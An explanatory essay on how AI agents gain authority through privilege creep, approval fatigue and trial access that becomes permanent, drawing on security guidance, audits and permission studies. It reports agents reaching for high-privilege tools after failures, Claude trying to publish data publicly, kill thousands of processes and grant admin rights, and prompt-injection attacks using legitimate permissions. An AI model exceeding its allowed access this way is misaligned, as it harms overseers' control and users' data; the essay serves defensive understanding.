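# Privilege creep, approval fatigue and rubber-stamping: how AI systems can gain authority without a decision to grant it

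## Permissions, approvals and authority: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands, sending messages or changing records. It can act on a company's systems only if someone has given it access, and in many products a person must also approve some of its actions before they run. Both controls can weaken with use. People may leave access in place after the purpose it was granted for has ended, and they may stop reading approval requests when they receive a steady stream of them. An agent could then end up with far more say over a company's affairs than anyone intended.

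Suppose a company lets an agent read its customer support tickets so that it can write a weekly summary of complaints. In the spring, the support team lets it reply to simple tickets. Staff are soon copying its refund suggestions into the payment system by hand, so a manager gives it permission to issue refunds, at first with a person approving each one. Wrong addresses cause many of the tickets, so the agent gets permission to edit customer records. By the end of the year, many tickets trace back to the same few bugs, and an engineer connects the agent to the tool that deploys code. Someone made each change for a reason, but people at the company never met to discuss whether one piece of software should do all of this.

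Security agencies already advise against such arrangements. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. Reading tickets to summarise them might qualify if the tickets held nothing sensitive, but deploying code would not.

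### How an agent acts

The model at the centre of an agent only produces output, usually text, and the software around it turns that output into action. The software sends the model its instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool with particular inputs, such as the number of a ticket to look up. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes much the same cycle.

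A tool call works only if the system at the other end accepts it. A permission is a technical right to perform a kind of action on a resource, such as reading a database or pushing code. A credential is the password, key or token by which a system proves that it holds a permission. Microsoft documents the steps for Foundry, its platform for building agents:

1. The platform proves to Microsoft's directory service that it may act for agents of this type.
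2. The directory issues a token that identifies the particular agent.
3. The platform trades that token for another one, which works only with the target service (a storage account, say).
4. The target service checks the token, looks up the roles that someone has assigned to the agent, and allows or blocks the call.

Step 4 checks the agent's identity against a list of roles, but does not check whether the action fits the reason for assigning the role. If the support agent's account has a role that covers refunds, a refund goes through even if it differs from those the manager had in mind.

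An approval prompt is a separate control that asks a person to allow or refuse an agent's proposed action before it runs. The idea is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, and saw it as valuable because it gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

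Users can switch off some approval prompts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the type of tool determines whether a prompt appears, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. When a prompt appears for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), the user can often choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves this answer as an allow-rule, a setting that lets a class of actions run without an approval prompt. The rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that code repository, whereas an approval to modify files lasts only until the session ends, according to the same document.

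An allow-rule saves an approval for reuse. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to check every access for authority, and they advised scepticism about saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone's authority may have changed since. They were writing about automatic checks, but a saved human approval can become outdated in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate raises this problem for agents, warning that if a system evaluates permissions only at start-up, an attacker can later exploit the old "allow" decision.

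Prompts and permissions can also change independently, which makes some changes hard to see. Suppose the manager who approves refunds tells the software to stop prompting for small ones. Nobody now looks at small refunds before they go out, but an auditor who compared the agent's permissions before and after would find no difference, because its account could already issue refunds.

### Whose permissions an agent uses

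An agent can act under its own account or on behalf of a person. Microsoft calls agents that act on behalf of a person assistive. They work for a signed-in user, often through a chat window, with permissions the user has delegated, and can reach only what that user may reach and has consented to share. Autonomous agents run in the background under their own identity, and their access depends on the roles and other permissions they hold themselves. In Microsoft's system, delegated permissions come through consent, while an administrator grants the permissions an agent holds in its own right, except for some high-risk ones that Microsoft blocks for all agents.

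The account an agent uses affects how its access builds up. An agent that borrows a person's permissions may also get permissions left over from that person's earlier jobs. An agent with its own account starts without old permissions, but it never resigns or retires, which is when an employer would normally close the account. Agents can also share an account. In Foundry, all the unpublished agents in a project use one identity, so a role that someone assigns for one agent applies to all of them. Publishing an agent gives it a new identity without the old roles, so someone has to assign them again.

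Many companies apparently do not know which arrangement they have. In a July 2026 security post, Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or some mix. After an incident, the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised the action. The post gives no counts, and Microsoft sells identity software, so this is a practitioner's description of the problem, not a measure of how common it is. NIST also treats the matter as unsettled. Booth and colleagues ask how to handle delegation in "on behalf of" cases and how to tie an agent's identity to the human who approves its actions. NIST was still soliciting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), after releasing a summary of the first round.

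### Capability, permission and real authority

People often run together three different facts about an agent:

- Its **capability** is what it can do if nothing stops it. (Saltzer and Schroeder use "capability" for something else, an unforgeable ticket that gives its holder access. Here the word has its everyday meaning.)
- Its **permissions** are the actions that other systems will accept from it.
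- Its **real authority** is the effective control it has over what happens.

The last term comes from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Different people or groups often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over a board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

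In Aghion and Tirole's explanation, a boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about a proposal may do worse by picking an alternative blind. If their interests are not too far apart, it is sensible for the boss to approve. A boss with too many matters to oversee has little time to learn about each one, and so loses effective control while keeping every formal right. Rubber-stamping in this sense, approving as a matter of form without an independent judgement that could lead to refusal, does not require laziness or bad faith. Aghion and Tirole were writing about people (their "agent" is a human subordinate), but their definitions also apply fairly well to software.

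In the support example, the agent can have some of the three without the others. At the start, the model may well be able to write a database command that deletes every customer record, but the agent's account has read access only, so it has the capability without the permission. It can also have the permission without the capability, if the engineer grants deployment rights when the model is too weak to write a working fix. If the company then switches to a stronger model, the agent can do much more with the same permissions.

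Real authority does not require a permission. If the agent had no access to the payment system and could only recommend refunds, but the manager approved every recommendation without opening the ticket, the agent would in effect decide who gets a refund. The manager would still have the formal authority and the only account that can send money. If she read the tickets and rejected some recommendations, the agent would have much less real authority, even with the same software and permissions. An inventory of permissions can therefore overstate or understate how much an agent in effect decides.

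### Least privilege and standing access

The standard rule for limiting permissions is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the ways in which privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They compared the rule to the military's "need-to-know".

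The rule assumes that someone can say what the job needs. That is feasible for a payroll program, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions the agent will need. A team that cannot predict them will obviously be tempted to grant broad permissions.

Permissions that seem harmless separately can also be risky in combination. An agent with access to a company's mail, documents, support tickets and source code can, as Microsoft points out, combine data and take actions that "no one explicitly authorized as a whole". The support agent's access to customer records and its access to refunds might each pass a review. With both, the agent can change the account details on a record and then pay a refund to that account. Many finance departments would refuse to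 give a single employee both permissions.

Least privilege also applies to how long access lasts. Standing access stays in force between tasks until someone withdraws it. The support agent's refund permission is standing access if it remains active when no refund is pending. The alternative is access that expires, which ends even if no one acts to withdraw it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends limiting permissions to the resources, operations and timeframes that a task needs, with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

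### How authority can grow without a decision to grant it

An AI system can gain authority when people don't withdraw its old permissions. Security staff use the term privilege creep for the gradual build-up of permissions beyond present need. It happens because people add permissions more readily than they remove them. TechTarget's *privilege creep* traces it in human employees to job changes, after which people rarely lose their old rights. An agent's job can change without any formal transfer. Microsoft describes a pattern in which a team gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it broader access than intended instead of redesigning the role.

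An agent can also gain authority through a trial. To find out quickly whether an agent is useful, a team may give it administrator rights for a pilot and plan to restrict them later. The pilot works, people start to depend on it, and the team never restricts the rights. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

People can also start approving requests without judging them. If a person sees hundreds of prompts and nearly all of them are harmless, they may scrutinise each one less, which is called approval fatigue. The control still looks intact from outside because the prompts still appear and the person still clicks. Unlike leftover permissions and extended trials, approval fatigue does not change the agent's technical access. It shifts real authority to the agent while the person keeps formal authority.

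### Access given and access taken

In all of these cases, a person grants access or gives up checking. In an attack, by contrast, someone takes access that nobody offered, and in a breakout, an agent gets past the barriers around it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes attackers who steal the keys or tokens that agents use to identify themselves. It also describes the "confused deputy", where a user with few permissions manipulates an agent with many into doing what the user could not do directly. If someone hides an instruction in a support ticket and the agent pays out a refund, the attacker has taken something, but the company gave the agent permission to pay refunds.

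The two therefore interact. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can do everything the agent can, including approve payments. The attacker takes this authority without permission, but the broad access the organisation granted earlier determines how much the attacker gets.

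Saltzer and Schroeder noted that to learn whether a user could reach a file, one must check both the user's current access and whether the user can change the access rules, or change who may change them. Similarly, an agent with permission to deploy code may be able to alter the software that limits it. If it gains new access this way, the case is hard to classify, because no person granted that access but someone granted the permission that made it possible. The agencies advise organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, which would avoid this ambiguity.

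### The question under test

Every permission the support agent holds came from someone who could have refused, so in one sense people decided on all of its authority. The claim being tested is that many small grants can add up to substantial authority that nobody decided to give as a whole.

For an AI agent to have gained authority in a company without a decision to grant it, two things must be true. First, the agent's output must settle matters of consequence, such as who gets a refund or what code customers run, without a person exercising independent judgement over them. Second, nobody with the right to decide can have reviewed and accepted the whole arrangement. If the head of support reads a full list of what the agent can do, thinks about it and signs, the company has delegated those powers, wisely or not. If she signs without reading the list, arguably nobody has decided to delegate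 them.

The result may or may not be harmful. A company might drift into the arrangement that a careful review would have chosen, or into one that it dislikes but can undo in an afternoon by deleting a role. The position is worse if the people who used to handle refunds have left and nobody else knows how, because withdrawing the permission would then stop refunds.

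## Why permissions accumulate and are rarely withdrawn

People add roles to an agent's account more readily than they delete them, so its access drifts beyond what its work requires. Both changes take about the same number of clicks, but they have very different consequences for the person who makes them, which explains much of the drift.

### Why people add access more readily than they remove it

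Suppose the support agent tries to issue a refund but its account lacks the permission. The payment system rejects the call, the ticket stays open, and the customer writes again. Someone in support notices within hours and asks an administrator to fix it. The administrator knows a colleague is waiting and can tell at once whether the fix has worked.

The quickest fix for an access-denied error often grants too much access. *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) traces many security mistakes to trial and error, which it attributes to poor feedback, since many systems give administrators too little information about why access was denied. An administrator who can't see which permission is missing may try a broader role and close the ticket if the error goes away.

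Now suppose the company moves refunds to another system, and the agent keeps its old refund permission. No call fails, so nobody files a ticket. Shen writes in *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* that human users report access they are wrongly denied, but a mistaken grant may go unnoticed until a security incident.

Even an administrator who finds the old permission has a reason to leave it alone. The person who asked for it may have changed teams, and a job that runs at the end of each quarter may still use it. If she removes the permission and the job fails, she will be blamed, but nobody will thank her for reducing the company's risk if everything keeps working.

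People may overestimate the risk that removing permissions will break ordinary software. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) built a tool that works out from an application's source code which permissions it needs, then cut several applications' permissions down to that set. In a local emulator of Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before. They attribute only one of the two failures to the cut, which happened because the tool had missed a call made through a third-party component. An administrator can't easily run the same check on an agent, because its code doesn't list the steps it will take.

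### A simple model of the build-up

Let N be the number of permissions an agent holds. People grant g new permissions a week, and each week they withdraw a fraction r of whatever the agent holds at that point. Then

dN/dt = g − rN

Early on, N is small and withdrawals are close to zero. As N grows, the same fraction removes more permissions, until withdrawals match grants. That happens when rN = g, so the number settles at g/r. An agent that starts with nothing holds

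N(t) = (g/r)(1 − e^(−rt))

permissions after t weeks.

In a made-up example, an agent receives two new permissions a week, needs each for only four weeks, and has 1% of its permissions withdrawn each week. At any time, it needs about 2 × 4 = 8 permissions.

| Time | Permissions held | Permissions needed | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 46 | 8 | 17% |
| 1 year | 81 | 8 | 10% |
| 2 years | 129 | 8 | 6% |
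| 5 years | 185 | 8 | 4% |
| Long run | 200 | 8 | 4% |

In the long run, the share of its permissions that the agent needs doesn't depend on how fast people grant them. The agent needs 4g permissions and holds g/r, so the share is 4r, or 4% here. If the company halves its grant rate, the agent ends up with 100 permissions and needs four of them, which is still 4%. If the company doubles its withdrawal rate instead, the agent also ends up with 100 permissions but needs eight of them, so the share rises to 8%.

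The model probably understates accumulation, because it assumes that withdrawals rise with the number of permissions held. If the administrator has time to withdraw only one permission a week however many there are, the total grows by one a week without limit, reaching 52 after a year and 520 after ten. On the other hand, a company may remove hundreds at once when it retires an agent or cleans up after an incident. Grants may also slow down once an agent holds a role so broad that it covers most new requests, and N would then stop growing only because the agent already had most of the access it might request.

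The count also treats every permission alike, so permission to read a calendar adds as much to N as permission to delete the customer database. The model doesn't account for permissions that become broader after someone grants them, or for what permissions make possible in combination.

### How one grant comes to cover more than its purpose

In Microsoft's July 2026 example, a team gives an agent a general "Reader" role because it is quick and the first use seems to need only read access. The role is broad from the start, and the team later widens it. Suppose it covers 40 systems and the agent comes to need to change settings on two of them. Write access to those two would be enough, but if the team replaces "Reader" with a role that can also write, the agent can change all 40. Microsoft calls this creep "quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited". It presents this as a common pattern but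 gives no customer, date or count, so the example illustrates how a role widens but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

Coding agents show the same problem with a single credential. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an assistant that connects to the code-hosting service GitHub with one of its older access tokens. With the usual repository access setting, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues, and a newer type of token could limit it to that. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after may involve a different repository. A user who doesn't want to make a new token for each task will probably keep the broad one.

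Permissions can also widen without anyone at the company doing anything. Cloud providers offer ready-made policies that bundle the permissions for a routine job, and the providers can change them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021 Amazon inadvertently added the right to read stored files to a policy for its support service. The policy should have given access only to information about the files.

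### How much access goes unused

Yeboah-Duako and Datta provide the best independent measurement of excess permissions. They examined 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. The median application held nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% of the applications held more than their code required. The averages are far higher because a few applications have nearly unlimited access, and the paper gives different averages in its introduction and its results. Their analysis tool misses some calls, so the applications may use some of the permissions that appear to be surplus.

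Some of the unneeded permissions look like leftovers. One application held 126 permissions for Amazon's image-recognition service and never called it. The paper describes such grants as provision for integrations that developers never built or later removed. In another application, 517 of 570 permissions were for a deployment tool, and the running program didn't need them. Most applications (88.6%) also gave all their functions one shared set of permissions, so each function held whatever any other function needed.

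Surplus access can also exist from the first day. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined the scripts that projects use to test and release code automatically. In 71.2% of them, developers had specified no permissions, in which case, according to the paper, GitHub grants full write access by default. Parkinson and colleagues cite a much larger study from 2022, in which 99.8% of 447,000 such workflows had more access than necessary. The software studies show that surplus access is widespread, but they provide much less evidence of how fast it grows.

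The most prominent figure for employees, that 96% of permissions go unused, comes from two companies with a commercial interest in the result. Oso, which sells permission controls for agents, and Cyera, which sells data security, analysed 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. Both published the figure, but they explain it differently. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, workers used 4% of the permissions they had. In Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), the 96% are workers who took no action in most applications, and the remaining 4% used 17% of their permissions.

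Oso and Cyera make different claims. If every worker held the same number of permissions, Cyera's figures would imply that workers used only about 0.7% of the total (4% of 17%). Oso's 4% would require the active workers to hold nearly a quarter of all permissions. That may be so, but neither company explains it.

The counting rules also matter. Oso counts a permission as used if the worker exercised it once in the 90 days, even on one record out of 500, which makes the unused share look smaller. The short window works the other way, since it counts a permission for the annual accounts as unused for most of the year. The finding that employees use a small part of their access is plausible, but the exact percentage deserves little trust. (It matches the 4% in the table above only by accident.)

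### What periodic reviews catch

Companies and public bodies are supposed to correct this accumulation with access reviews, in which someone checks who can do what and removes permissions that no longer make sense. Public auditors regularly find that this has not happened.

GAO's *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026), an audit of the US tax agency by Congress's watchdog, found that the agency did not consistently remove system access from employees on administrative leave. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, the audit also found that the agency did not regularly review user permissions on key financial and personnel systems. In a Virginia audit of digital security at more than a dozen state agencies, universities and hospitals, about a quarter of the findings concerned managing or removing access, the public radio station WVTF (2026) reported.

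Audits in the Australian state of New South Wales give some idea of how common these failures are. In the 2025 audit, five of 26 agencies were late to deactivate the accounts of people who had left, and four had granted access without proper approval, according to IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector*. iTnews' *NSW agencies found wanting in privileged access review* reports that nine of 26 agencies had weak control of high-privilege accounts. At one agency, former project staff still had such access, and an account stayed active for months until management flagged it.

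So most of those agencies passed on each count, at least on paper. Survey results are worse. TechRadar reports that 48% of 1,000 technology and security chiefs admitted that former staff still had access, but the survey comes from CloudEagle, which sells software for managing such access.

All of this evidence concerns people's accounts. Organisations fail to withdraw some of this access even though a person's departure sets a date for ending it. Withdrawal rates for agents without such a date would presumably be lower, but the audits don't test this. They count failures, but estimating r requires the share of permissions that each review removes.

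### Allow-rules in Claude Code

The most direct figures on an agent product come from Claude Code. Allow-rules, which let a class of actions run without a prompt, can pile up much as permissions do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how users had set up their approvals as of June 2026. The percentages have different bases:

| Share | What it counts | Percentage of what |
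|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | wrote an allow-rule for shell commands by hand | active command-line users |
| 5% | have a rule that allows every shell command | not stated |
| 43% | have a rule for an interpreter such as Python | not stated |
| 62% | have used the mode that bypasses prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | "users" |
| 25% | start with prompts bypassed | interactive sessions |

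A rule that allows an interpreter, such as Python, is hardly narrower than a rule that allows every command. If Claude Code may run any Python program without asking, it can write one that deletes files or sends data somewhere. Anthropic calls interpreter rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything.

How many users have such broad rules depends on what the 5% and the 43% are percentages of, which is not stated. If they are shares of all active command-line users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets arbitrary code run. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about 24% of active command-line users wrote one. At least roughly a quarter of active command-line users had therefore given up a large part of the protection.

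The 62% and the 25% can't be added to the other figures. Many of the people who clicked "don't ask again" presumably also wrote rules by hand. The 25% is a share of sessions, not users, so one person who always bypasses the prompts and starts ten sessions a day counts ten times.

Anthropic also reports that the share, apparently the 49.5%, is rising by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that pace everyone would have a rule within a year, so the growth must slow. The rise fits the idea that people add rules and rarely delete them. But a change in who uses the product could also raise the share, and Anthropic doesn't report how many rules users deleted.

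Anthropic published these numbers to support replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. But the numbers come from what users did in the product, which makes them better evidence than a survey. The post also shows how an old rule can outlast a change of system. In the new mode, Claude Code ignores the broadest allow-rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

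### Why the total exceeds the sum

The support agent's access to both customer records and refunds is one risky combination, but others give an agent wider access. Suppose an agent may read the store where a company keeps its passwords and keys, and may also run code. Neither permission alone would let it log in to a database, because it needs the first to get the password and the second to use it. With both, it can log in and do whatever the password's owner can do, though none of that access appears among the agent's own permissions.

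The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of permissions. Eight permissions form 28 pairs, the 81 permissions in the model after a year form 3,240, and 200 form 19,900. The great majority are harmless, but a reviewer who checks whether each of the 81 permissions is reasonable by itself doesn't examine any of the pairs.

Some dangerous combinations need three parts. Parkinson and colleagues use software developer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads content from strangers, and can communicate with the outside. In a case security researchers reported in 2025, someone could place instructions in a public GitHub repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. Each step used a permission the agent legitimately had. Parkinson and colleagues add that the agent doesn't need to have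 all three parts at the same time. If it reads private data, loses that permission, and then gets the right to post publicly, it still has the data in its context.

#### Inherited and borrowed access

An agent that works under an employee's account gets all of her permissions, including the ones she never uses. Oso gives the example of a sales manager with eight types of permission who used two of them in 90 days. An agent with the same access starts with all eight, and the manager may not know about the other six. If the share of permissions that employees don't use is close to the vendors' figures, a company that connects agents this way gives them many unused permissions that accumulated over years.

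Agents with their own accounts create a different problem, because people can act through them. *AI Agent Permission Creep*, a post on the software blog tianpan.co, describes a marketing agent with broad access to customer data. A new employee who was not allowed to see that data asked the agent for an analysis of lost customers, and its answer included sensitive records. The database had checked the agent's permissions, not hers. Her own permissions were correct throughout, and no one had to trick the agent. The post names no company or source, so the story is best read as an illustration.

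#### Whether anyone could check all of this in advance

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gives a mathematical version of the problem. It represents a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users, programs and objects. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it.

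In one example, a program may read a file indirectly if it has the right to go through a second program that can read it. The command gives the first program the read right and immediately takes it away. Afterwards the table is the same as before, although the program has had access to the file.

They then ask whether a right can leak, meaning that some sequence of commands would put it into a cell where it was absent. They prove that this is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer correctly for every system. A sequence of these simple commands can imitate any computer program, using the table as its memory. An algorithm that always detected leaks could therefore determine whether any given program will stop, which Alan Turing had shown in 1936 to be impossible. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors elsewhere in the paper,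 but this result stands.

A company may still be able to check its agents, because the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all systems. Harrison and colleagues stress that one may still be able to prove a particular system safe. They give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admit that such systems are not very realistic. A company with a few dozen agents will probably face a more ordinary problem first, because nobody has a complete list of the permissions and the tools that can pass them on.

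### Whether unused permissions do any harm

One could object that accumulated permissions matter little, since employees have held far more access than they use for decades and companies have mostly lived with it. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* gives the usual explanation, that people work slowly, have to sleep, and know they may have to answer for what they do. The objection applies to agents too if they also leave their surplus permissions unused.

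Oso and Cyera claim that AI agents don't leave excess permissions unused. Oso rates agents as highly likely to test every capability they have, but its report includes no measurements of this. The survey evidence is not much stronger. tianpan.co cites a survey of 205 security chiefs and architects in which 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI reported a security incident, compared with 17% of those that enforced least privilege. But an organisation that has had an incident is more likely to check its agents' permissions and find that they were too broad.

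Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents use high-privilege tools when low-privilege ones would do. They built 544 simulated tasks and gave the agent six tools for each, three with low privileges and three with high ones. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could do the job, so that an agent would have no good reason to pick a high-privilege tool. The researchers made low-privilege tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, and recorded how often an agent used a high-privilege tool within five turns, before it had tried all the low-privilege ones.

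Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Three models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, stayed below 10%. The failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only five tasks, but it turned to one in 13 more after trying one low-privilege tool, and in another 35 after trying two.

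*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, identifies some of the reasons. When a request covers several items, a model may choose a tool that works across all resources, even though it could use a narrow tool once per item. A model may also treat the narrow tool's lack of an optional feature as justification for using the powerful one.

These results suggest that an agent can use surplus permissions during ordinary work, with no attacker involved, because another tool timed out. But Yang and colleagues did not test people, so the study doesn't show that agents do this more often than staff would. An employee whose usual tool has failed twice may well try the administrator login too. The tasks were also simulations, and several of the models already have successors. The wide gap between the best and worst models suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour considerably.

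The number of tasks an agent does may matter more than how inclined it is to seek privileges it doesn't need. Suppose an employee and an agent both seek needless privileges in 2% of their tasks. An employee who does ten tasks a day would do so about once a week, while an agent that does 500 would do so ten times a day.

Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which its automated reviewer stopped Claude. The company selected these successes for its own product, but they involve real work. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, much as the models in the simulation turned to a broader tool after an error. In another, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand machine instances, which would have destroyed training runs in progress. In the third, someone asked Claude to set up read-only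 access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control over the entire cloud account. If the reviewer had not stopped this, an agent would have granted excess access from the first day.

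## How access granted for a trial becomes permanent

A team that tries out an agent usually plans to give it access for a few weeks, then decide whether to keep it and on what terms. If the team never makes that decision, the agent keeps the access it was given for the trial, which is often more than the job needs.

### From trial to routine

Suppose the company with the support agent also runs a six-week trial of a finance agent that matches incoming invoices to purchase orders. Nobody knows which records the agent will need, so an engineer gives it administrator rights over the accounting system "to see what it can do". He could choose a narrower role, but he would have to guess which permissions to include, and a wrong guess would mean several days of access errors for the team.

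The security team usually spends a month reviewing new software, but it approves this agent in an afternoon because the agent is supposed to be gone by summer. The team could easily set an expiry date on the account when it approves the agent, but it assumes the engineer will close the account himself.

The trial goes well, and at the six-week meeting the finance team reviews how accurately the agent matched invoices and agrees to carry on. This is the best opportunity for a full decision, because the right people are together and have the results. But they have met to discuss whether the agent works, and nobody asks what access it should have from now on.

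Over the following months, the purchasing department starts paying some suppliers early based on the agent's matches, and someone builds the month-end report from the same matches. Either team could ask for a review first, but both assume the agent is already an approved system. A year later, an auditor asks who authorised an agent with administrator rights and finds only one approval, which was for a six-week trial.

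NHIMG's *When does AI agent access become standing privilege?*, a page for security practitioners, says the change happens at the end of the pilot, when temporary permissions stay active because the agent is useful and nobody wants to interrupt it. It suggests checking whether the organisation can show when and why it granted the access, and when the access expires. The finance team could show when and why it granted the access, but the reason would be a trial that ended ten months ago, and the team would have no expiry date to give.

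The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that organisations start an agent with little access and autonomy, increase both in phases, and keep evaluating the agent to decide when to expand or reduce its access. The agent then gets more access only if someone decides to grant it, unlike in the finance trial, where the agent would have kept the access it had unless someone decided to reduce it.

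### Why access outlasts the trial

#### Access continues by default

Most accounts keep working until someone closes them, so a team that does nothing when a trial ends has in effect renewed the access. If the account had an expiry date, the access would end unless someone extended it.

A deadline can force people to act, but they may not act as intended. In April 2026, US federal agencies had to bring their "high-impact" AI uses into line with minimum risk practices or stop using them. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that several agencies changed their public lists of AI uses around that time, with some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label. The label depends on whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, so people can disagree about whether it applies when a person signs off at the end.

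#### Credentials without an expiry date

An organisation may stop using a service while the credential it issued to that service still works. This happened with Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records, using tokens that let one application access another without a password. An access token often expires quickly, but an application can also hold a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without further approval.

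According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers stole customers' tokens from the cloud environment of Drift, which Salesloft owns. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report for Google that the attackers used the tokens to copy Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August.

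One victim, the security company SpyCloud, describes itself in *Salesloft Drift Incident* as "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift. Its token still gave access to its Salesforce data, and SpyCloud cut off that access only when it learned of the possible intrusion. Cloudflare (2025), another victim, was still using Drift, so its credential still had a purpose, but the company started replacing its integration secrets weekly only after the attack.

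The age of the tokens is less clear. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, writes that many dated from months earlier, but he names no source and works for Okta, which sells identity software. SpyCloud and Google's investigators give no issue dates, though SpyCloud's account shows that at least one token outlasted the business relationship it served. Drift was an ordinary commercial service, but a token issued for a trial would also persist if nobody revoked it.

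#### Accounts without an owner

Kolhe imagines an auditor who finds that an agent's task ended on day 10, the employee responsible left on day 30, and the agent read customer data on day 45. The company can reply only that the token was valid for 90 days.

Staff turnover is a particular problem for trials because their conditions are often informal. The finance engineer knows that the administrator rights were meant to last six weeks, but he may have written this only in an email. When he leaves, his successor finds a working account with administrator rights and no sign that they were temporary, so she has no more reason to question them than any other setting she inherited.

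The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of agents, periodically comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any not listed. This would catch an agent nobody had recorded, but not the finance agent, which someone registered at the start of the trial. The registry would also need to record an end date and a current owner to catch that agent.

### The cost of withdrawing access

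Even a company that reviews the access may decide to keep it. A manager who weighs the consequences will withdraw an agent's access only if they expect keeping it to do more harm than removing it. Removal does more harm with each process that comes to depend on the agent.

Let p be the chance of a serious misuse or error in a year, L the loss if it happens, and T the number of years the manager looks ahead. The expected harm is then pLT. Let c₀ be the cost of replacing the agent's original work, c the cost of rebuilding one process that depends on it, and n the number of such processes. The manager withdraws the access if

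pLT > c₀ + cn

In a made-up example, the finance agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss, or an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Replacing its original work would cost $2,000, and rebuilding each dependent process would cost $4,000.

| Dependent processes | Cost of withdrawal | Decision looking one year ahead (harm $10,000) | Decision looking three years ahead (harm $30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
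| 0 | $2,000 | withdraw | withdraw |
| 1 | $6,000 | withdraw | withdraw |
| 5 | $22,000 | keep | withdraw |
| 10 | $42,000 | keep | keep |

The agent is equally dangerous in every row. A manager who looks one year ahead would withdraw its access if she decided at the end of the trial, but would keep it if she decided a few months later, only because other teams had started to use its output. She would switch to keeping it after two processes rely on that output if she looks one year ahead, and after seven if she looks three years ahead, so a manager who thinks only about this year's budget gets locked in sooner.

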